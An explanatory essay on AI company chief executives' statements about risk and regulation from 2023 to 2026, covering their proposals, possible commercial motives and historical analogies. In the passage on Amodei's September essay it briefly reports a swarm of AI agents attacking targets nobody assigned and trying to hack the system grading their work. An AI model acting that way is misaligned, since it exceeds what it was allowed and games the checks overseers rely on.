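# How much weight governments should give to AI chief executives' statements about risk and regulation

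## What have the heads of AI companies asked governments to do?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Only a handful of companies do this. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which he and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis signed himself chief executive in July 2026, but news reports from that September give his title as chairman. Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta, and Elon Musk heads xAI, which now goes by the name SpaceXAI. Microsoft and Nvidia are also relevant, though less central. Satya Nadella is Microsoft's chief executive, and Mustafa Suleyman runs its AI division. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs the chips that most of these models run on.

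Since 2023, the heads of AI companies have told governments how dangerous AI may become and how the law should respond. Their requests have ranged from requiring a licence for every powerful model to passing no new laws, and some executives have taken quite different positions in different years.

### Why officials listen, and through what channels

A government has less access to an AI model than the company that made it. The company's staff work with the model before its release, know how they trained it, and have the records of what went wrong in testing. Officials see what the company publishes and what government testers can find with the access the company gives them. In the United States, those testers work mainly at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the Commerce Department.

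The executives openly discuss governments' lack of technical knowledge and information. Musk said in the summer of 2026 that it was "quite difficult for someone in the government" without deep technical knowledge to judge whether a company should release a model (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). He proposed giving competitors a week or two to examine each other's models. Amodei concedes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that regulators often lack the information they need. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a new testing body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would at first develop its tests in consultation with the companies it tests.

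This kind of dependence is one reason people worry about regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. Capture can happen without bribery. In information capture, for example, a company gains influence because regulators depend on the facts and analysis it supplies, and this can happen even when everyone involved is honest. Lobbying is different from capture and means paid or organised contact with officials to change laws or rules. A chief executive's essay may or may not serve the same ends as the company's lobbying.

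In American law, preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. This matters for AI because California and New York acted before Congress did, with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so a federal law could either build on those rules or override them. Notice and comment is the procedure in which a US agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider the public's written comments before finalizing it. The procedure leaves a written record, but much of what this section describes happened outside it.

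Chief executives' views reach policymakers in roughly three ways. Testimony to a legislature is public, and lawmakers can ask questions. An essay lets the executive set out a whole scheme without interruption. Private meetings leave the least record, and in practice they overlap with the essays. Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026, and three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal built on the same template, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations. But Hassabis had already been talking to the administration, and called what he was hearing "very positive" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The essay may have publicised an idea that officials already had before them, rather than prompted the review.

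Altman has used the same mixture. At the G7 summit on 17 June 2026, he sat next to President Trump and was the first chief executive to speak at a long lunch with heads of state, where discussion turned to an international standards forum he had suggested. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) attributes the speaking order to an OpenAI official, so that detail is the company's own account. In late July, he met administration officials again while OpenAI and the administration were discussing voluntary safety testing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI, Trump Administration Discuss Voluntary AI Safety Testing* (2026).

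### From licences to a light touch, 2023 to 2025

The public requests began on 16 May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, when Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he told the senators. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold. Asked for specifics, he proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities, and audits by independent experts. Later that month, he and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that the most advanced AI would probably need an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes.

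On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make preventing human extinction from AI a priority, along with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed. The statement proposed no particular law, which helps to explain how rivals could agree on it. It was also a much weaker request than the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Musk signed that letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did not.

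Amodei testified before the same Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He compared the models of the near future to cars and aeroplanes, and asked that new models pass safety tests, some run by outsiders, before release. In his June 2026 essay he describes the 2023–2024 period rather differently. He says that the form of the risks was then too unclear for good legislation and that Anthropic "ultimately" settled on transparency, meaning that developers should disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic's view changed after the testimony, but his requests did not grow steadily bolder over time.

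Altman's emphasis moved in the other direction. In a July 2024 op-ed for the Washington Post, he described AI as a contest between the democratic vision of the United States and the authoritarian vision of China and Russia. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described the op-ed's general undertone as being that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself, though Altman also asked for better cybersecurity, investment in infrastructure and new models of global governance.

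On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing about winning the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be for America to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior government approval, and Altman answered that it "would be disastrous". He also said that he found it hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of state rules and preferred a single "light touch" federal framework. Cruz's question was a leading one, and Altman did not say that he opposed every standard. But two years earlier Altman had himself proposed a licence that a government could withhold, which is a form of prior approval.

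Not every company made this turn. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times that the ban was "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. Anthropic later supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, a similar Illinois bill, SB 315.

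### The plans of mid-2026

The warnings became stronger again at the start of 2026. In January Amodei published a 38-page essay in which he wrote of "real danger" and said that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. In February Altman told a summit in Delhi that AI urgently needed regulation and that the world might want "something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He had proposed this in May 2023, but had said little about it to Congress in the year before the summit.

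Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview then alarmed governments because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software, and this changed what officials were willing to consider. The Trump administration had opposed AI regulation on principle, but over the summer it stepped in twice to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI at the beginning of June, and within about six weeks the heads of three frontier developers had each published a plan that went further.

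OpenAI was first, publishing a paper on domestic policy on 2 June. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to build a national framework from what state laws already have in common, and to make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. The executive order had given the job of evaluating risks to the National Security Agency, an intelligence service. OpenAI preferred civilian scientists, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted, although Altman endorsed the order. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that reviewed the blueprint provision by provision, highlights its phrase for writing state rules into federal law, "reverse federalism". In July Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, repeated the phrase on the company's behalf in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Altman had complained about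 state laws in 2025. A year later, his company still wanted a single federal standard but proposed basing it on state laws.

Altman's own proposal, made in the Financial Times on 1 July, was for a US-led international forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Amodei's June essay took as its model the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground unsafe aircraft. Hassabis chose the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokers pay for and that polices them under a federal agency's supervision.

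Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published two days after Hassabis's essay, compared these schemes and found that all three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, a body to set standards and certify compliance, and American leadership of any resulting system. All three cited cyberattacks and biological weapons as near-term dangers and wanted the rules to apply only to the few most powerful models.

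Amodei and Hassabis differ on which models should count. Amodei would set the threshold at an amount of computing power, which a company knows before it starts training. Hassabis would use scores on benchmark tests that the new body keeps up to date, so a cheaply trained but very capable model would also qualify, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer gives it away. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

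They also differ on what should happen to a model that looks dangerous, and Amodei asked for the most. Under his proposal, testing would be mandatory from the start and would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the release. Hassabis would begin by having companies voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Altman's forum would offer access to frontier models and markets only to those who comply.

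The two proposals are somewhat closer than Axios suggests when it presents the disagreement as one over whether the government should be the sole final referee. Amodei would let private organisations do the testing, provided that the government authorises and inspects them, and Hassabis's scheme ends in a mandatory test that could keep a model off the market. They differ mainly on timing and on who holds the power at the start. These differences matter because a voluntary scheme that is meant to become mandatory might stay voluntary, and Hassabis gave no date for the change, saying only that it "could quickly follow". He did want the body itself running before the end of the year.

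His plan drew the widest praise. According to Fortune (2026), Nadella and Suleyman endorsed it, as did Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box. Altman and Musk also praised it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the framework "excellent" and wrote that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" on third-party testing. That was an overstatement, since Zuckerberg had published nothing on the matter, though Axios had heard that he was working on a memo.

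### "We must slow the pace"

None of the mid-2026 plans asked the companies to slow down immediately. Hassabis said his standards body might one day coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic said in June that it would spend the coming months working with governments, researchers and rivals to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported this promise along with the doubts of several academics. In an essay that month, Amodei warned against getting ahead of the evidence.

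By 12 September Amodei had changed his mind. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He said this had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading their work. The damage was slight, but he feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet by turning its computers into a network that the swarm controlled.

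The essay sets out three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they can check its safety practices from within. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competitors who agree to hold back can run into legal trouble.
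3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

For the third step, Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. As ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises them, the easiest would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI harder still. He said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He also thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

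*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three of Dario Amodei's rivals responded to his essay within nine hours. Musk posted "Dario is right" at 11 a.m. Washington time, and at 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Hassabis said that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that "the details need working through". Musk had also signed the letter of March 2023, although Berkowitz says he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

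It is hard to say how much the three men agreed to. Musk's three words commit him to nothing specific, and Hassabis approved only a general direction. Altman went further, calling the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promising that OpenAI would have them too. He also said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. OpenAI had taken a similar position a few days before the essay, when Lehane wrote that the company would press for a common international way of deciding when to slow or halt development, and would accept slower gains in capability as a result, as Huamani reports. But Altman also said that progress would remain rapid under pacing, only "slower than it otherwise could be", and nobody specified a rate.

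Microsoft's leaders gave a more qualified answer. Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked embedded evaluators, but objected to leaving the matter to "a handful of entities". He wanted other countries, other fields and universities to have a say. Suleyman shared the aim of developing AI safely but criticised Anthropic for treating Claude too much like a person, which he thinks makes the risks worse.

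On 23 September Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council. Altman said the moment "calls for extreme care" and asked for international standards, fast and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them. He added that decisions of this weight "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Amodei told the council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and also claimed that Anthropic had the industry's best record of preventing such risks. Both promised to slow down when safety required it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI.

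### The executives who want no new rules

Zuckerberg and Huang disagreed with nearly all of this. Zuckerberg argued on X in mid-September that each company should ensure its own safety. He wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to go no faster than safe training allows, and pointed out that a company whose model causes harm faces "significant liability". His argument depends more on whether courts and markets already give companies strong enough incentives than on the technology, and it could hold even if AI can cause harm.

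Huang was blunter, saying "We don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations" because, in his view, the market already punishes companies that release unsafe products. He thinks that each firm should hold a product back until it is confident that customers will appreciate it, and that innovation and safety do not conflict. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that both men also played down the fear of runaway AI.

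The two camps met on 29 September, when Trump hosted a lunch at the White House. The guests included Huang, Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Nadella, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Trump then announced a voluntary accord and told reporters that the companies "have to self-police". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed the text, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

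Zuckerberg spoke in favor of the accord at the White House. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, he said that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and that the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended. He could sign without abandoning anything he had said two weeks earlier, because the accord left enforcement to the companies. It gave Amodei much less than he wanted, as he had been asking since June for government power to block a release. However, the same magazine reported that the White House was considering giving the framework legal force.

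Amodei renewed his request at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It credits the accord with recommending steps similar to his embedded evaluators, who had by then begun work at Anthropic, and outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators in every frontier company, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a general duty to pace. This law would govern how fast companies build models, whereas in June he had asked the government to judge finished ones. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states would go on building and because he believes that companies can make AI safely, but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, criticizes this part of the essay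 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), saying that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but does not really argue for it.

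## Why would a company ask to be regulated?

At the end of November, Amodei asked Congress for a law that would limit how fast his own company may work. Most people would expect the head of a company to want no new laws, as Huang does, so Amodei's position takes more explaining.

The simplest explanation is that Amodei believes what he says about the danger. But a company can also support a rule because it will hurt competitors more, or because it will prevent a stricter one. A warning can advertise how powerful the product is, or win over investors, recruits and voters. A company might also want to go slower but expect to fall behind unless its competitors have to slow down too. Several of these can be true of one executive at once, and he may not know which matters most. These explanations lead to different expectations about what a company will ask for and when, so the record makes some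 of them more plausible than others.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had reviewed regulations for the US government, published an article called *Bootleggers and Baptists*. His example was the laws that close liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think it wrong to sell alcohol on a Sunday. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also favour them because they shut down legal competitors for one day a week. The two groups do not have to cooperate. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the bootleggers benefit from the result. Yandle thought that rules with both kinds of support were more likely to pass and to last.

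People who support a rule for moral reasons tend to care that it exists, while those who support it for commercial reasons care about its wording. In the late 1970s, American environmentalists and the producers of high-sulphur coal both backed a rule that made new power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Many power stations could have cut their emissions more cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal, but the rule gave them much less reason to do so.

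Critics most often accuse AI companies of wanting regulation in order to raise their rivals' costs. Steven Salop and David Scheffman, also in 1983, showed that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as the measure raises competitors' costs more. Safety rules can work this way because much of the expense is fixed. If testing, audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year whatever the size of the company, they take 0.1% of revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion and 20% at one that brings in $100 million. The rules can also favor a company that already runs the tests, because it pays little extra when the law requires them, while an equally large competitor may have to start from scratch.

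If AI companies were doing this, their proposals would probably bind smaller or less prepared competitors and look a lot like what the companies already do.

### Tobacco, CFCs and Facebook

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, sold about half the cigarettes in the United States when Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009. The company had supported regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for most of a decade, and so had health groups such as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Its main competitors, Reynolds and Lorillard, fought the bill, which opponents nicknamed the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The opponents had a point, because limits on advertising make it harder for a challenger to win smokers from the leading brand, and the Act also required FDA clearance for new products.

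Philip Morris also had motives other than market share. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone (2005) studied the company's internal documents in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*. They found that the company hoped regulation would improve its position in lawsuits and repair its public image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale.

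Philip Morris kept roughly half the market for the following ten years. The public probably gained too, though it is hard to say how much. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 21% in 2009 to under 12% in 2022, but smoking had already been falling for decades, the federal cigarette tax rose sharply in 2009, and many smokers later switched to e-cigarettes. The Act also had gaps that suited the industry. It did not allow the FDA to ban cigarettes outright, and it banned other flavours but not menthol.

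DuPont's case turned out better for the public. The company made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, but DuPont resisted regulation for over a decade. In 1986 it supported international limits, a year before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. In early March 1988 its chairman still told senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

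By then CFCs were an old product with thin margins. DuPont had a head start on substitutes, which cost more and would not sell well while customers could still buy CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's money in the air* that this shaped the company's strategy. So DuPont had a bootlegger's reasons for backing a rule that the world needed. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040. Some of the substitutes proved to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

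In March 2019 Zuckerberg wrote in the Washington Post that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. Facebook was then under federal investigation after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of users. Zuckerberg praised the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which some evidence suggests had favoured companies like his. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and found that, in the week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. The sites were more likely to keep the big suppliers, so Facebook and Google gained share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

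Congress passed no general privacy law in the years after Zuckerberg's article, so the public gained little from it. Facebook could say it had asked for rules while it kept operating under the old ones. Philip Morris and DuPont eventually supported specific measures that governments then enforced against them, whereas Zuckerberg named four subjects for regulation and left the drafting to others.

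### Investors, recruits and voters

In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 27 September 2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press wrote that the two companies stood to gain money from their planned stock listings and political advantage before the November midterm elections. The experts, analysts and former government evaluators she interviewed thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. An Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned that month and called for a pause in development. By Burke's account, the companies used the resulting attention to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital.

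In reply, Anthropic said that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's reply carries some weight because the company had asked for safety testing in 2023, long before it had shares to sell to the public. But it does not explain why the warnings became so much louder in 2026. The cause might have been the listings, or the security incidents and faster progress that the executives cite, all of which happened in the same few months.

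A warning that a product threatens humanity could appeal to investors because it also advertises the product as extremely capable. It could also make the company look careful, and therefore less likely to cause a disaster or be shut down by the government. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported in June that critics were already calling the warnings a calculated move to win over investors. If that were the main motive, the warnings would probably cluster around product launches and stock market listings, fade once the company had raised its money, and avoid anything that would put off customers.

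The timing of the warnings partly fits the idea that they are marketing. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes how, in June, both companies issued warnings while launching models, offering free usage and filing to go public. But frontier developers now release models so often that almost any warning will fall close to a launch. What the companies choose to disclose fits the idea less well. In July, OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which suggests a powerful product but would hardly reassure a business looking for a reliable one.

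Anthropic relaxed its restrictions while courting customers before its listing. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported on 2 September that a new release would interrupt users' medical and biology questions 85% less often and some users' cybersecurity work roughly 60% less often. Ten days later, Amodei published his call to slow down. This could be read as hypocrisy, or as a sign that the old filters blocked too many harmless requests. Either way, it suggests Anthropic thought customers wanted fewer safeguards.

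Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei published his second essay, in which he asked for more than he had in the first. The timing counts somewhat against the idea that he was only trying to sell the offering, but a listed company still has a share price to protect, and OpenAI had not yet listed. Anthropic's listing papers are not much help in judging its motives. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, reads them as a sign that the company is worried about its regulatory future, but American securities law requires a company to list such risks whatever its chief executive believes.

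The political motive is harder to rule out. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and voters used the midterms to show that they were unhappy about AI, according to an expert quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A company that expects new laws has good reason to propose some first. But if Amodei hoped to win support in Washington, he had had little success by December, when *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

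In his November essay, Amodei acknowledges that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and says he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice, which Amodei offers as proof that good behaviour spreads through competition. The recruits' choices also mean that a reputation for caution has commercial value, because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers.

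### Safety as a moat

Harrison Rolfes, a senior research analyst at the data company PitchBook, made the most direct accusation in the Associated Press analysis. Hürriyet Daily News' version, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), quotes him as saying, "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector." He expects the leading companies to end up "using the safety as the reason".

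The mechanism Rolfes describes is mainly financial. If the leading companies look like the safest bet, investors will give them money, and companies such as Nvidia and Google will sign deals to supply them with computing power. Smaller competitors then find it harder to grow. This could happen without any new law. The mechanism is difficult to test, because investors would probably favour the companies with the best models anyway.

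The claim that regulation itself will protect established companies from competitors is easier to check, because each proposal has to define whom it covers. Anthropic (2026) would apply its June framework only to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic done in training) and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, an earlier Anthropic proposal, suggested a revenue cut-off of around $100 million. A company that wanted to burden start-ups would not normally raise the cut-off fivefold.

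The bills in Congress take a similar approach. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June, would put binding duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Its definitions largely match those in the recent state laws (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose duties vary with a developer's size (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A Commerce Department official could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

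That power to raise thresholds addresses an objection from Dean Ball, a policy researcher who has since joined OpenAI. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that frontier AI advances quickly, so a fixed threshold that covers only the leaders today will later cover smaller companies that may struggle to comply. The problem is worst for a threshold based on computing power alone. A revenue test protects small companies for longer, although a well-funded start-up could spend a billion dollars on research before it had much to sell.

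陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a Chinese-language analysis for the business site Huxiu, counts five companies above Anthropic's thresholds: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. 陈 argues that these incumbents could adapt at the lowest cost, while latecomers would have to pay a great deal to enter the market. But a latecomer would not have to pay until it was already large, so the moat claim is a weak account of how the current proposals would harm small start-ups.

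It better explains competition among the five. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and wants the government to require them of everyone else. Anthropic would have to do little more to comply, while Meta or xAI might have to change how they work. This would resemble Philip Morris's contest with Reynolds, another large company, more than a large company's attack on newcomers. It would not prove bad faith, since a company that sincerely believed in a practice would also adopt it first and then ask others to follow.

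Hassabis's plan bases its threshold on test scores, which leaves small companies more exposed to regulation. There is a good safety argument for this, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. But officials should also look hardest at compliance costs here.

### A weaker law in place of a stronger one

Companies sometimes support a mild rule to avoid a harsh one, or a national rule to avoid fifty state ones. Companies with these motives would probably ask for legislation when stricter laws looked likely, seek preemption of state laws, and accept new government powers only with narrow conditions attached.

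A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, had several of these features. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, and to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could halt a model on its own. According to 陈, no AI incident that companies had publicly disclosed would have met the standard.

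*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could forestall stronger regulation later. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would have overridden so much state law, he was not convinced that it was better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had asked to see the company's June proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would eventually like to see in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Within days the company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety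 backlash*).

Events that summer help explain the draft. In June the government had ordered restrictions on Anthropic's newest model with little warning and no settled procedure. Fortune (2026) reported the view that such orders have a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue the same way. A company in that position could want a law because it fears its own government. A court hearing and a written standard would be very valuable to it, even if the same law gave officials formal powers they now lack.

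This is probably the best-supported commercial motive, at least for Anthropic, but it does not fit everything the company has done. In 2025, Amodei argued against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though staying quiet would have been easier and the ban would have spared Anthropic the state rules it now has to follow.

### When nobody can afford to slow down alone

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to the signatories, "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down by itself.

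The prisoner's dilemma is a standard game theory example of how two parties can each make a sensible choice and both end up worse off. In this version, two AI companies each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers are invented, and higher is better for the company.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

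A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred to slow down together and get 3 each.

A law can change this. Suppose the government imposes a fine worth 2 points on any company that races. Racing against a slow competitor now brings 2 points instead of 4, and racing against a fast one brings −1 instead of 1. Slowing is the better choice in both cases, so both companies slow down and get 3 points each. Any fine above 1 point would have the same effect. Each company therefore has a selfish reason to want a law that punishes its own behaviour, as long as the law also binds its competitor.

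In his September essay, Amodei argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If this explains why companies ask to be regulated, we would expect them to make large promises on condition that others join, and only modest ones alone. That is roughly what has happened. Anthropic took on embedded evaluators by itself but wants agreements and laws to govern the overall pace. There are exceptions. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident led it to pause training without waiting for anyone. According to 陈, Altman also said at a conference in September that it is dangerous for a company to slow down or act responsibly only if its competitors do.

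The values in the table depend on what the companies believe. Zuckerberg and Huang do not accept that racing is dangerous, so they might value the bottom right-hand corner (both race) above the top left (both slow down). They would then have no reason to want a law. The table also covers only two players and leaves out others, such as Chinese developers. If those developers keep racing, a slowdown among American companies may not bring the safety that would justify it.

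Two companies that wanted to fix prices would face the same table. Each would like to charge more, neither can do it alone, and both would welcome an enforceable agreement. A joint slowdown could also save the companies a lot of money on research and computing power, which is one reason antitrust law makes them nervous about arranging one. The difference is that customers lose from price-fixing, while they and everyone else would gain from a slowdown if the danger is as large as Amodei thinks.

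### Evidence that they mean it

Amodei and Altman gave these warnings before they had anything to sell, which one would not expect if the warnings were insincere. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei, who was not then working in the technology industry, debated strategy with others worried about superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing organisations could be persuaded to cooperate on safety. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

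People with less to gain have said much the same. Alexander points to Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. He also cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. So the chief executives did not invent the danger, even if they use it to their advantage. But someone can be sincere about a danger and still propose a law that suits his company. Altman's record is also less consistent than Amodei's, because he said little to Congress about extreme risks in 2025, when Washington had little interest in them.

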